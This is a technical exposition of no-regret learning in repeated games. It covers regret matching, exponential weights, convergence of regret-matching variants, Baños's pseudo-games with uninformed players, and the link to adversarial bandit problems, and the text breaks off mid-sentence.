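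Blackwell's proof supplies a strategy. If the current average lies outside $S$, the player finds the closest point of $S$ and draws the hyperplane through it, perpendicular to the line joining that point to the average. The player then uses a mixed strategy that puts the expected next loss vector on the same side of the hyperplane as $S$. This moves the average towards $S$ in expectation, apart from an error that shrinks with more rounds. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, shows that the distance to $S$ shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt n$. The same strategy works for some non-convex sets, provided that whenever the average lies outside $S$, a suitable mixed strategy exists for at least one closest point.

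### Playing in proportion to positive regret

For regrets, the one-round games have an easy solution. The half-spaces that matter have the form $a\cdot u\le 0$, where no entry of $a$ is negative. The player needs a mixed strategy $p$ with

$$\sum_i a_i\big(\ell(p,j)-\ell(i,j)\big)\le 0\qquad\text{for every move } j.$$

Let $A$ be the sum of the weights $a_i$, and play $p_i=a_i/A$. Then $\sum_i a_i\,\ell(i,j)=A\,\ell(p,j)$, so the left-hand side is zero for every $j$ and every loss matrix.

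Blackwell's strategy also settles the weights. To find the closest point in the target region, replace every positive regret with zero and leave the others alone. The line from there to the current point has the positive regrets as its entries. The player should therefore choose action $i$ in round $t$ with probability

$$p_{i,t}=\frac{(R_{i,t-1})_+}{\sum_k (R_{k,t-1})_+},$$

where $x_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If no regret is positive, Blackwell's theorem allows any choice. This rule is regret matching, or "unconditional" regret matching when it has to be told apart from Hart and Mas-Colell's conditional version, which compares pairs of actions and leads to correlated equilibrium. Perchet credits Blackwell himself with first deriving no-regret play from approachability, and notes that Hannan's paper mentions the idea at its end.

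In this example of rock-paper-scissors, a win has a loss of 0, a draw 1/2 and a defeat 1. The table gives regrets in units of 1/2 so that they are whole numbers. This scaling doesn't change the probabilities. Each triple lists the values for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Probabilities | Player | Opponent | Change in regrets | New regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
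| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | paper | rock | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 |

When rock loses to paper, paper would have earned one half-point more and scissors two more, so the player next chooses scissors twice as often as paper. Winning with paper in round 3 lowers the regrets for rock and scissors to zero, so the player chooses paper for certain in round 4. An opponent who knows the rule will answer with scissors. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are then 2, 3 and 1, and the player randomizes again.

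Round 2 illustrates the theorem. If the opponent plays rock, the regrets change by $(-1,0,-2)$ when the player draws paper and by $(1,2,0)$ when the player draws scissors. The expected change is $(1/3,\,4/3,\,-2/3)$, which is perpendicular to the current regrets $(0,1,2)$, since $4/3-4/3=0$. The same is true for the opponent's other two moves.

### How fast the regrets can grow

These right angles limit the growth of regret, by an argument close to Pythagoras's theorem. Let $\Phi_t=\sum_i (R_{i,t})_+^2$ be the squared length of the positive part of the regret vector. For any numbers $x$ and $y$, $(x+y)_+^2\le (x_++y)^2$, so

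$$\Phi_t\;\le\;\Phi_{t-1}+2\sum_i (R_{i,t-1})_+\,r_{i,t}+\sum_i r_{i,t}^2 .$$

The middle sum has expected value zero given the past, because the player chooses in proportion to the positive regrets. The last sum is at most $N$, because no regret changes by more than 1 in a round. The expected squared length therefore grows by at most $N$ per round, and after $n$ rounds it is at most $nN$. The largest regret cannot exceed the length of the positive part, so

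$$\mathbb E\,R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{nN}.$$

The regret for the action just played does not change, so $N-1$ can replace $N$. In round 2 of the example, the squared length goes from 5 to 14 if the player draws scissors and to 1 if the player draws paper. The average is about 9.7, just under the inequality's bound of 10.

The bound holds even if the opponents respond to the player's past actions, because the argument uses only the expected change given the past. The player also doesn't need to know the number of rounds or the scale of the losses in advance. If all losses were a hundred times smaller, the player would choose each action with the same probability as before, and the bound would also be a hundred times smaller.

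Hannan consistency requires more than a bound on the expectation. Perchet also shows that the probability that the distance to the target region exceeds $\eta$ in any round from $n$ onwards is at most a constant divided by $\eta^2 n$. For every positive $\eta$, this bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the average regret vector approaches the region with probability 1.

A player can get a sharper result by calculating regrets from the expected loss $\ell(p_t,J_t)$ instead of the actual loss. The middle sum is then exactly zero in every round. The mixed strategies depend only on the opponents' moves, and the first section's argument gives

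$$R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{nN}+\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 293, against 435 for uniform noise on the losses.

Regret matching on actual losses also limits the player to matching the best fixed action in the long run, however predictable the opponents are. The player chooses only actions with positive regret (or, if there are none, say an action with zero regret), and the chosen action's regret doesn't change in that round. After every round, at least one action therefore has nonnegative regret. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the average external regret converges to exactly zero.

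### The general class

Regret matching uses ordinary distance, and other measures of distance give other strategies. In the paper that they published in 2001, Hart and Mas-Colell describe a whole class. A strategy in the class applies the same map $\sigma$ to the average regret vector $x$ in every round to obtain a mixed strategy. Whenever some regret is positive, the map must satisfy two conditions:

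- $\sigma(x)$ is proportional to the gradient of a function $P$, the potential, whose slopes change continuously.
- $\sigma(x)\cdot x>0$.

Every such strategy is Hannan consistent in every finite game.

The potential measures how far the regrets are from the target region. Any nonnegative weights meet Blackwell's condition, so a player can meet it by choosing each action in proportion to the slope of $P$ in that action's direction. The expected change in regrets is then orthogonal to the gradient, so to a first approximation the potential does not rise, and it can rise only through its curvature. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi derive finite bounds by adding up the curvature terms. The calculation with $\Phi_t$ is the quadratic case.

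The condition $\sigma(x)\cdot x>0$ requires "better" play, meaning that the mixed strategy must have a lower expected loss against the opponents' past frequencies than the player's actual average loss, though it need not be the best reply. Without this condition, the theorem would admit absurd strategies. Suppose one action always loses 1 and another always loses 0. Always playing the bad action has a smooth potential, namely the regret for that action, but leaves the player with an average regret of 1.

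Continuity excludes two natural rules that sit at opposite ends of a family. For any exponent $\alpha>0$, let the player choose each action in proportion to $(R_{i,t-1})_+^{\alpha}$. All these strategies belong to the class, and $\alpha=1$ is regret matching. As $\alpha$ grows, the player favours the action with the largest regret more strongly, and the limit is fictitious play. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the player gives equal probability to every action with positive regret. For the regrets 1, 3 and 2 in the example, the probabilities are:

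| Rule | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities ($\alpha\to0$) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Regret matching ($\alpha=1$) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| $\alpha=10$ | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Fictitious play ($\alpha\to\infty$) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both limits fail. The potential of fictitious play is the largest regret, $\max_i x_i$, which is not differentiable where two actions tie for the maximum. The alternating opponent keeps returning the player to such ties. Elsewhere the potential is locally linear, so fictitious play accumulates regret only through ties.

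The rule of equal probabilities fails more subtly, since it does randomize. Hart and Mas-Colell give a counterexample that carries over directly to matching pennies. Suppose the player first names heads and the opponent names tails. Tails then has positive regret and heads has none, so the player must name tails next, and the opponent names heads and wins. Both regrets are now positive, so the player tosses a coin each round, and the opponent names tails until the regret for heads is back at zero. This cycle repeats forever. In the long run, the opponent names tails in two thirds of the rounds and the player loses two thirds of the rounds, whereas always naming tails would have lost only one third. The average regret therefore stays near 1/3.

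The reason the map must come from a potential is less obvious. Hart and Mas-Colell show the need with a vector game in the plane, where the target is the origin. The player takes the direction pointing away from the origin, turns it through a fixed angle, and applies Blackwell's condition to the result. The directions vary continuously and lie on the correct side of the target. But they are not the gradient of any potential, because the potential would have to rise all the way around a circle centred on the origin and still return to its starting value. The opponent can push the average at right angles to the player's direction in every round, so the average spirals outwards. Hart and Mas-Colell do not construct the corresponding example for regrets, which would need at least three actions.

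### Exponential weights

A player using fictitious play does not need to know their own past losses, because those losses add the same amount to every regret and so do not affect which is largest. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no strategy that meets both of their conditions can keep this property and also have a potential without edges. If adding a constant to all regrets never changes the player's choice, the potential must depend only on the largest regret, and so it has edges.

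Exponential weights get around this by smoothing the target region as well. The player chooses action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta R_{i,t-1}}$, or equivalently $e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}$, where $L_{i,t-1}$ is the total loss of action $i$ so far and $\eta>0$ sets how strongly past losses matter. The potential is

$$G_t=\frac1\eta\ln\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\eta R_{i,t}},$$

which lies between the largest regret and the largest regret plus $(\ln N)/\eta$. It is a rounded version of the potential of fictitious play.

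The bound takes only a few steps. Calculate the regrets from expected losses. At the start all regrets are zero, so $G_0=(\ln N)/\eta$. In round $t$ the potential changes by

$$G_t-G_{t-1}=\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i p_{i,t}\,e^{\eta r_{i,t}},\qquad r_{i,t}=\ell(p_t,J_t)-\ell(i,J_t).$$

Under the probabilities $p_{i,t}$, the numbers $r_{i,t}$ have mean zero, and they lie in an interval of length 1. An inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's then limits the change to $\eta/8$. The largest regret is at most $G_n$, so against any fixed sequence of moves

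$$\mathbb E\,R_n\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

The first term is the price of rounding the edge and the second is the price of the remaining curvature. They are equal when $\eta=\sqrt{8(\ln N)/n}$, which gives the bound quoted earlier,

$$\mathbb E\,R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac n2\ln N}.$$

For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, $\eta$ is about 0.024. The probability of playing the leading action is then 0.56 with a ten-point lead and 0.91 with a hundred-point lead.

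With a fixed $\eta$ the second term grows in proportion to $n$, so a player who plays indefinitely must lower $\eta$ over time. If $\eta$ falls like $1/(\varepsilon t)$, the player applies the same map to the average regrets in every round, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's class. The average regret may then settle as high as $\varepsilon\ln N$, so exponential weights belong to the class only if the target region is slightly enlarged. For exact Hannan consistency, $\eta$ must fall to zero more slowly than $1/t$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use $\eta_t=\sqrt{8(\ln N)/t}$, which roughly doubles the bound but does not require the player to know $n$.

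The strategies differ most when there are many actions. For the family with exponent $\alpha\ge1$, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the bound $\sqrt{n\alpha N^{2/(\alpha+1)}}$. This is $\sqrt{nN}$ for regret matching. With $\alpha=2\ln N-1$ it becomes $\sqrt{e\,n(2\ln N-1)}$, which grows with $N$ almost as slowly as the bound for exponential weights. For 10,000 rounds, the bounds on expected regret are:

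| Actions | Regret matching | $\alpha=2\ln N-1$ | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 313 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 590 | 186 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 851 | 263 |

With a million actions, the guarantee for regret matching is useless over 10,000 rounds, since a player can't lose more than 10,000 in that time anyway. But these bounds describe the worst case and can be a poor guide to performance in practice. Programs that compute strategies for poker run a separate copy of regret matching, or of a close variant, at every decision point in the game. Their designers prefer it partly because losses may have very different scales at different decision points, and regret matching has no $\eta$ to tune at each one.

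### How fast two regret matchers reach equilibrium

These programs let two copies of a strategy play a zero-sum game against each other. Each copy learns the other's whole mixed strategy after every round, so the results don't depend on chance. The duality gap of a pair of mixed strategies is the total amount that the two players could gain by switching to best replies, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. After $n$ rounds, the gap for the players' average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by $n$. A regret of order $\sqrt n$ therefore gives a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$, and making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

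Most programs use regret matching$^+$, a variant Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014 that resets every negative regret to zero after each round. The derivation of $\sqrt{nN}$ still holds, and an action that was bad long ago can return to use much sooner. Another variant, predictive regret matching$^+$, uses the latest round as a forecast of the next, so it counts that round's regrets twice when choosing the next mixed strategy. This variant is usually the fastest in practice, but Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, point to a game with three actions per player where the variant's gap shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$ in numerical tests.

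They trace the problem to the length of the regret vector. When the vector is long, one more round hardly changes the mixed strategy. In predictive regret matching$^+$ the vector can shrink, and the player's strategy then makes large jumps that the other player cannot anticipate. Zhang and colleagues shift the forecast regrets by a common amount in each round so that the length never decreases. Their version reaches a gap of order $1/n$, the best possible rate for plain averages, and still has no parameters to tune. To make its forecast, it must evaluate the losses one extra time per round. Sullins (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, proves that forecasting with the previous round's losses works just as well, and that each player's regret then stays below a constant however long they play.

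Constant regret does not contradict the lower bound of order $\sqrt{n\ln N}$ from the first section, because that bound concerns the worst possible opponent, whereas the opponent here follows a similar rule and gradually becomes predictable.

In practice the two copies usually take turns to update, and researchers have only recently begun to explain why this helps. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, study a version that gives the forecast half its usual weight. With alternating updates it reaches a gap of order $1/n$, although the regret vector may shrink. The mixed strategies, and not only their averages, converge to a single equilibrium. In one game they construct, the strategies never converge under the same rule and from the same starting point if both players update at once. For predictive regret matching$^+$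 with the full forecast and alternating updates, Nguyen and colleagues know of no general guarantee, even though it is among the best methods on test games.

In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) study the version with the additional evaluation. They prove that the length of each player's regret vector rises to a finite limit and that the current mixed strategies converge to one equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and the final step size is small enough, the gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round near the equilibrium. They tested 216 random games, and all 184 whose limit they could resolve numerically met the step-size condition.

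Outside zero-sum games, resetting negative regrets can matter far more. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) construct games in which both players always receive the same payoff. Ordinary regret matching can still need exponentially many rounds in the number of actions before its current strategies come near an equilibrium. The one good action has built up a large negative regret, and play stalls until that regret becomes positive again. With the reset, the players come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. Both rules always keep every player's regret below $\sqrt{nN}$, so a player can have almost no average regret while the current strategies remain far from equilibrium.

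## Baños's pseudo-games: playing without knowing the game

Hannan's strategy and regret matching both use the losses that the player's other actions would have brought, which a player in an unknown game never learns. Rosenfeld's *Adaptive Decision Processes* (1962) took a step towards such games by studying a repeated zero-sum game with some unknown payoffs, where each action affects both the player's payoff and what the player finds out. In 1968 Alfredo Baños considered a player who is given only a list of actions, and proved that this player can still secure the value of the game in the long run.

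### The model and the theorem

Baños used the word "pseudo-game" for a game in which at least one player lacks complete information. In the case Baños studied, the player knows only that they have a finite number $N \geq 2$ of actions. After each round they see their own loss but not the opponent's move, and they do not know what moves the opponent has. The opponent knows the whole game, may have infinitely many moves, and can base each move on everything both sides have done so far, including the player's past mixed strategies.

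The losses may be random, with a separate probability distribution for each pair of an action and a move. Baños requires only that a single finite number bound the expected squared loss for every pair, so the losses themselves need not lie between fixed limits. The player need not know this number.

The player in a pseudo-game cannot calculate the value $V$, or a mixed strategy that guarantees it. Baños nevertheless proved that there are rules for choosing mixed strategies from past play and past losses such that, whatever the opponent does,

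$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n X_t\;\le\;V\qquad\text{with probability }1,$$

where $X_t$ is the player's loss in round $t$. Nobody can guarantee a lower average, even with full knowledge of the game.

The same rule has to work in every game with $N$ actions. A player with two unlabelled buttons might be playing matching pennies, where choosing by a fair coin toss achieves the value, an average loss of 1/2. The player might also be in a game where the first button never loses and the second always does. The value of that game is 0, but tossing a coin loses half the rounds. A rule that satisfies the theorem must bring the average loss down to 0 in this game and hold it to at most 1/2 in matching pennies, even though the player doesn't know which of the two it is.

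### Why the player holds a strategy for a whole interval

The player has to try out mixed strategies, because every deterministic plan fails in matching pennies, including the obvious one of trying each action for a while and then settling on the better one. But a single round is a very poor test of a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, the loss in a round is either 0 or 1, even if the strategy loses exactly half the time on average.

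Baños's rules therefore divide the rounds into intervals. Within an interval, the player keeps the same mixed strategy and draws an action from it each round. Interval $k$ contains $\lfloor k^\alpha \rfloor$ rounds, for some constant $\alpha>1$. With $\alpha=2$, the first interval is round 1, the second is rounds 2 to 5, and the third is rounds 6 to 14.

An opponent who knows the player's past mixed strategies can tell which one is in use from the second round of the interval, and can change tactics at any time. The average loss over an interval is therefore no guide to how the same strategy will do later. But it can still show that a strategy is unsafe. Suppose the player happens to be using a strategy that guarantees $V$. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected loss in the next round is at most $V$, because the opponent must move without seeing the draw. This is true in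 every round, however the opponent adapts. If the variance of the losses is at most $\sigma^2$, Chebyshev's inequality then gives

$$\Pr\big(\text{average loss in interval }k\text{ exceeds }V+\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2 L_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the length of the interval. So if a strategy does much worse than $V$ over a long interval, it is probably not one that guarantees $V$.

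The inequality may also explain why Baños takes $\alpha>1$. The sum of $1/k^\alpha$ over all $k$ is then finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma a strategy that guarantees $V$ has an average above $V+\varepsilon$ in only finitely many intervals. This argument fails when $\alpha\le1$ because the sum is then infinite.

### A rule that secures the value

The following rule fits Baños's description and has a short proof. It is a reconstruction, and Baños's own rules may work differently.

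1. Make a finite list of evenly spaced mixed strategies. With two actions, the list might give the first action the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Use each strategy on the list for one interval, and record its average loss.
3. After that, always use the strategy with the lowest record. If it does worse in the new interval than its record, replace the record with the higher figure.
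4. After many intervals, move to a finer list and start the records again.

A strategy's record is its worst result since the current list came into use. The player never needs to know $V$ or the scale of the losses.

Suppose the list is fine enough to contain a safe strategy, meaning one that keeps the expected loss at or below $V+\varepsilon$ against every move. Apart from finitely many intervals with very bad luck, its record never rises above $V+2\varepsilon$. The player always chooses the strategy with the lowest record, so any other strategy that averages more than $V+2\varepsilon$ in one interval is not chosen again until the list changes. With the 11 strategies in the example, the opponent can inflict at most ten such intervals.

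A few bad intervals have little effect on the average loss. After $K$ intervals the player has played about $K^{\alpha+1}/(\alpha+1)$ rounds, and no interval is longer than $K^\alpha$, so one interval makes up at most a fraction of about $(\alpha+1)/K$ of the rounds. With $\alpha=2$ and 1,000 intervals, even the ten longest contain only 3 per cent of the rounds. If each interval were twice as long as the one before, the latest would contain half of all the rounds, and one bad interval could greatly increase the average loss. The player can wait until the bad intervals hardly affect the average before moving to a finer list. As the lists become finer, $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and the limit superior of the average loss is at most $V$.

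### How fast the average approaches the value

Baños also looked for a rate of convergence that holds with probability 1 and found that $\alpha=(N+2)/N$ is a good choice. The reconstructed rule gives the same exponent.

A mixed strategy over $N$ actions has $N-1$ free probabilities, so a list with spacing $\varepsilon$ contains on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{N-1}$ strategies. Each may cause one bad interval. After $K$ intervals the average loss therefore exceeds $V$ by at most about

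$$\varepsilon+\frac{1}{K\varepsilon^{N-1}},$$

leaving out constant factors. A finer list contains a better strategy but takes longer to search, and the best compromise is $\varepsilon=K^{-1/N}$.

The intervals must be long enough to detect differences of this size. With $\varepsilon=k^{-1/N}$ in interval $k$, the bound from Chebyshev's inequality is proportional to $1/k^{\alpha-2/N}$, and the sum of these bounds is finite only if

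$$\alpha>1+\frac2N=\frac{N+2}{N}.$$

Baños's exponent lies exactly on the border, where making $\varepsilon$ larger by a logarithmic factor is enough to keep the sum finite. If the intervals are shorter, chance obscures the differences between neighbouring strategies, and if they are longer, the player uses each bad strategy for too many rounds.

Since $K$ intervals contain on the order of $K^{\alpha+1}$ rounds, the excess over $V$ shrinks like $n^{-1/(2N+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is very slow, as the last column shows.

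| Actions | $\alpha$ | First four interval lengths | Increase in rounds needed to make the excess ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1, 4, 9, 16 | $10^6$ times |
| 3 | 5/3 | 1, 3, 6, 10 | $10^8$ times |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1, 2, 5, 8 | $10^{10}$ times |
| 10 | 6/5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | $10^{22}$ times |

These figures are specific to the reconstruction, but any rule that tries mixed strategies one at a time has a similar difficulty, because the number of strategies grows quickly with $N$. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, avoid this search by estimating the losses of the $N$ single actions. The excess in their bound on the player's expected average loss shrinks like $\sqrt{(N\ln N)/n}$, so making it ten times smaller takes only a hundred times as many rounds, whatever $N$ is. But their player has to know a range that contains all the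 losses.

### Securing the value is not Hannan consistency

Baños's theorem guarantees only the value of the game. In matching pennies, a Hannan-consistent player does better than that against an opponent who favours one side of the coin. If the opponent names heads in three quarters of the rounds, the value is still an average loss of 1/2, but Hannan consistency guarantees a long-run average loss of at most 1/4.

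Against some opponents, though, the theorem guarantees more than it first appears to. Suppose that in every round the opponent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4. The player cannot distinguish this from a game in which the opponent has only one move, and heads loses with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 3/4. Baños's model allows random losses, so it includes that game, whose value is 1/4. The player uses the same rule in both games and the losses follow the same probabilities, so the average loss is at most 1/4 in the long run.

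The argument works for any game and any mixed strategy $q$ that the opponent repeats forever. The one-move game has value $\min_i\ell(i,q)$. By the law of large numbers, this is also the long-run average loss of the best fixed action in hindsight, so regret per round vanishes against such an opponent. The argument requires one rule for all games with $N$ actions. If the rule could vary with the game, tossing a fair coin would suffice for matching pennies, even though it loses half the rounds against the biased coin.

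The same reasoning applies to opponents who change their mixed strategy within limits. Suppose the probability of heads varies arbitrarily between 0.6 and 0.9 from round to round, with a long-run average of 3/4. The player then faces a game in which each of the opponent's moves is a coin with a bias in this range. In that game, always naming heads loses at most 40 per cent of the time on average, and no strategy guarantees a lower loss rate, so the value is 0.4.

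The argument gives nothing extra once the opponent uses both pure moves. An opponent who names heads in three rounds out of four, in a changing pattern, plays heads with certainty in some rounds and tails with certainty in others, so the game restricted to these two moves is still matching pennies.

| Opponent in matching pennies, with heads in 3/4 of the rounds | Baños's theorem | Hannan consistency |
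|---|---|---|
| Tosses the same biased coin every round | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Varies the probability of heads between 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| Names heads or tails in a changing pattern | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A rule can secure the value in every unknown game without being Hannan consistent, as the reconstructed rule shows. Each time the player starts a new list, the opponent tests every strategy on it. If a strategy plays heads more than half the time, the opponent plays tails throughout the interval; otherwise the opponent plays heads. With steps of 0.1, the fair coin has a record of about 1/2, and every other strategy has one of about 0.6 or more.

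After the tests, the opponent names heads in three rounds out of four for as long as the list is in use. The player keeps tossing the fair coin, because its record remains the lowest, and loses half the rounds. Always naming heads would have lost a quarter of them, and the test intervals make up a vanishing share of the total, so the average regret approaches 1/4. It would approach 1/2 if the opponent named heads in every round after the tests.

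The rule fails because it records only the worst result of each strategy. That is the right record for a player who wants protection against the worst opponent, but it stops the player from noticing that a strategy which once did badly has since become very good.

### Players without a prior

Nimrod Megiddo returned to the problem in *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players* (1980). Theorists of such games usually assume that players start with a probability for each game they might be in. An uninformed player can then update these probabilities during play, but a guarantee that holds on average over the possible games may fail in the one being played. Megiddo's players have no such probabilities. Like Baños, Megiddo proved that an uninformed player can secure the value of whatever game is being played if it is repeated forever. The benchmark is again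 the value, so this result does not give Hannan consistency either.

Some later work in the same spirit let the player observe more. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games Part II* (Shimkin and Shwartz, 1996) is also about strategies that do well in every possible state of nature, with random rewards and an uninformed player, but it assumes perfect observations. Auer and colleagues study the harder setting, in which the player sees only their own payoffs. They cite Baños and Megiddo as having studied this setting, and prove that a strategy of their own is Hannan consistent in it.

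## How an unknown game becomes a bandit problem

Herbert Robbins, under whom Hannan studied in North Carolina, gave the bandit problem its standard form in 1952. In his version, each slot machine pays out at random from its own fixed distribution, and the gambler has to find the best machine while playing. The opponent in a pseudo-game, by contrast, need not follow any fixed distribution. Research on the two problems ran in parallel for quite some time before anyone recognized the game as a kind of bandit problem, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012). Auer and colleagues made the connection clear. *Gambling in a rigged casino*, an early version of their work, gives an adversary complete control over the payoffs and applies a strategy for this setting to an unknown matrix game.

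### From the game to the bandit

One round of an unknown game, as a single player experiences it, goes like this:

1. The player chooses a mixed strategy $p_t$, using only their own past actions and the losses these brought.
2. The opponents choose their joint move $J_t$.
3. This move picks out one column of the loss matrix, which contains a loss $\ell(i,J_t)$ for each of the player's $N$ actions.
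4. The player draws $I_t$ from $p_t$, suffers the loss $\ell(I_t,J_t)$, and sees only that number.

In the rigged casino, the owner sets a loss for each of $N$ machines, and the gambler pulls one machine and sees only its loss. The gambler and the player have the same information and suffer the same losses. They also have the same regret, because the definition of $R_n$ uses only the columns that were played. A strategy for the casino therefore works in the game with the same guarantee.

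The adversary in the bandit problem must be allowed to react to the player's past actions. Suppose the player has one opponent, who uses regret matching. The opponent's next move depends on its regrets, which depend on what the player did in earlier rounds. The move also depends on the opponent's random draws, but we can imagine that the opponent made them all before play. Once the draws are fixed, each move is a function of the player's past actions, $J_t=g_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1})$, which is how the first section defined a non-oblivious adversary. A guarantee that holds against every such adversary therefore holds for every set of draws. The same argument works for several opponents who react to one another if we go through the rounds in order.

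Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi accordingly describe Baños's problem as exactly equivalent to the bandit problem with a non-oblivious adversary.

### What the player can ignore

A commuter chooses between two roads every morning. Given what everyone else does today, the first road would bring a loss of 0.3 and the second a loss of 0.5, including the delay that the commuter's own car would add. The commuter learns only the loss on the road they take. Their regret is the same whether 800 other drivers or one engineer controlling the traffic lights produced these losses. It also does not depend on what the others want, what losses they suffer, or whether they cooperate.

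The matrix can also change from day to day. If a lane closes, the same moves by the others produce a different pair of losses, but the commuter still faces one pair per day, so the guarantee still holds. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, use road traffic as an example of a game whose players come and go and whose payoffs vary. They point out that the best fixed action may do badly in such a game, in which case matching it achieves little.

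The bandit problem also covers random losses, which Baños allowed. We can treat chance as another opponent that draws a loss for every action in each round, including those the player does not take.

A bandit player never sees the opponents' moves, and the bounds of Auer and colleagues also do not depend on $m$, the number of moves open to the opponents. Hannan's bound of $\sqrt{6mn}$ grows with $m$ because Hannan's player counts how often each move has occurred. Auer and colleagues remark that their result for zero-sum games extends, under suitable assumptions, to opponents with infinitely many moves, and that their strategy may be a practical alternative to linear programming for solving a very large known game.

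The player needs to know the number of actions and, for these bounds, a range that contains all the losses. The opponents must still choose their moves without seeing the player's current draw.

### From the bandit back to a game

The reduction also works in reverse. Suppose the adversary in a bandit problem chooses each round's losses from a finite list of vectors. Write the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix. The adversary is now an opponent whose moves are the columns, and a gambler who knows only the number of machines is a player in an unknown game. With two actions and losses of 0 or 1, the matrix is:

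| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Second action** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $N$ actions and losses of 0 or 1, the game has $2^N$ columns. If the adversary may instead choose any losses between 0 and 1, the opponent has infinitely many moves, which Baños's model already allowed.

Matching pennies consists of moves 2 and 3, but a player in an unknown game cannot rule out moves 1 and 4, and so needs a strategy that also works in the larger game. Therefore, if no bandit player can achieve a result, no single strategy for all unknown games can achieve it either.

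### Why guarantees against fixed moves may fail

Auer and colleagues set up their bandit problem with an oblivious adversary, who assigns all the losses before play begins. In a repeated game, the opponent can react to the player's past actions, so the same bounds must hold against an adversary who does this. Auer and colleagues leave this extension to the reader as an "easy but lengthy task", but it turned out to fail for one of their claims.

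The first section showed that, under full information, guarantees against oblivious adversaries also hold against opponents who respond to the player. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state this as a lemma, which requires that the opponents' past moves completely determine the player's mixed strategy. The regret calculated from expected losses, $\sum_t\big(\ell(p_t,J_t)-\ell(i,J_t)\big)$, then depends only on the opponents' moves and never exceeds the bound $B$.

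Under bandit feedback, this sum also depends on the player's own draws, which determine what the player sees. The guarantee against oblivious adversaries now bounds only the average of the sum over the draws, which is at most $B$ for each fixed sequence of moves. The sum may be much larger than $B$ for some draws if it is smaller for others. An opponent who sees the draws can respond to each pattern of draws with the moves that are worst for the player, and the bound on the averages does not protect against this.

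The condition can fail under full information too, as it does when Hannan's player reuses the same noise in every round.

A game with two actions and two rounds is enough to see the effect. Let the player choose at random in round 1, then keep the same action if it brought a loss of 0 and switch if it brought a loss of 1. Against any moves fixed in advance, the expected regret is at most 1/2:

- If the two actions have different losses in round 1, the player always takes the better one in round 2, whichever they drew first. That action also has the lowest total at the end, so the only expected regret is the 1/2 from round 1.
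- If the two actions have equal losses in round 1, the player is equally likely to take either in round 2, and the expected regret is again at most 1/2.

Now suppose the opponent can respond to the player's actions. In round 1 both actions have a loss of 0, so the player will keep the same action. In round 2 the opponent gives that action a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The player loses 1 and would have lost nothing with the other action, so the regret is certain to be 1.

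A better strategy can reduce this damage but not remove it. Dani and Hayes (2006), in *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, compare the best possible strategies in this small game. They find that an oblivious adversary can force an expected regret of 1/2 and that one who responds can force 2/3. The second figure is correct if the opponent never gives both actions a loss of 1 in the same round. Without that restriction it should be 3/4. The opponent can force 3/4 by choosing one of four plans with equal probability:

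- give a loss of 1 to the first action in both rounds;
- give a loss of 1 to the second action in both rounds;
- give no losses in round 1, then a loss of 1 to the action that the player took;
- give both actions a loss of 1 in round 1, then a loss of 1 to the action that the player did not take.

Every strategy has an expected regret of 3/4 against this mixture. The player can keep expected regret to at most 3/4 against any opponent by following the rule above with probability 3/4 in round 2 and doing the opposite otherwise. Dani and Hayes note that under full information, the opponent gains nothing by responding to the player.

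### Three versions of regret

Researchers on bandits use three quantities that all go by the name of regret. The realized regret is $R_n$ itself, which differs from one run of the game to the next. The expected regret is its average over all the random draws,

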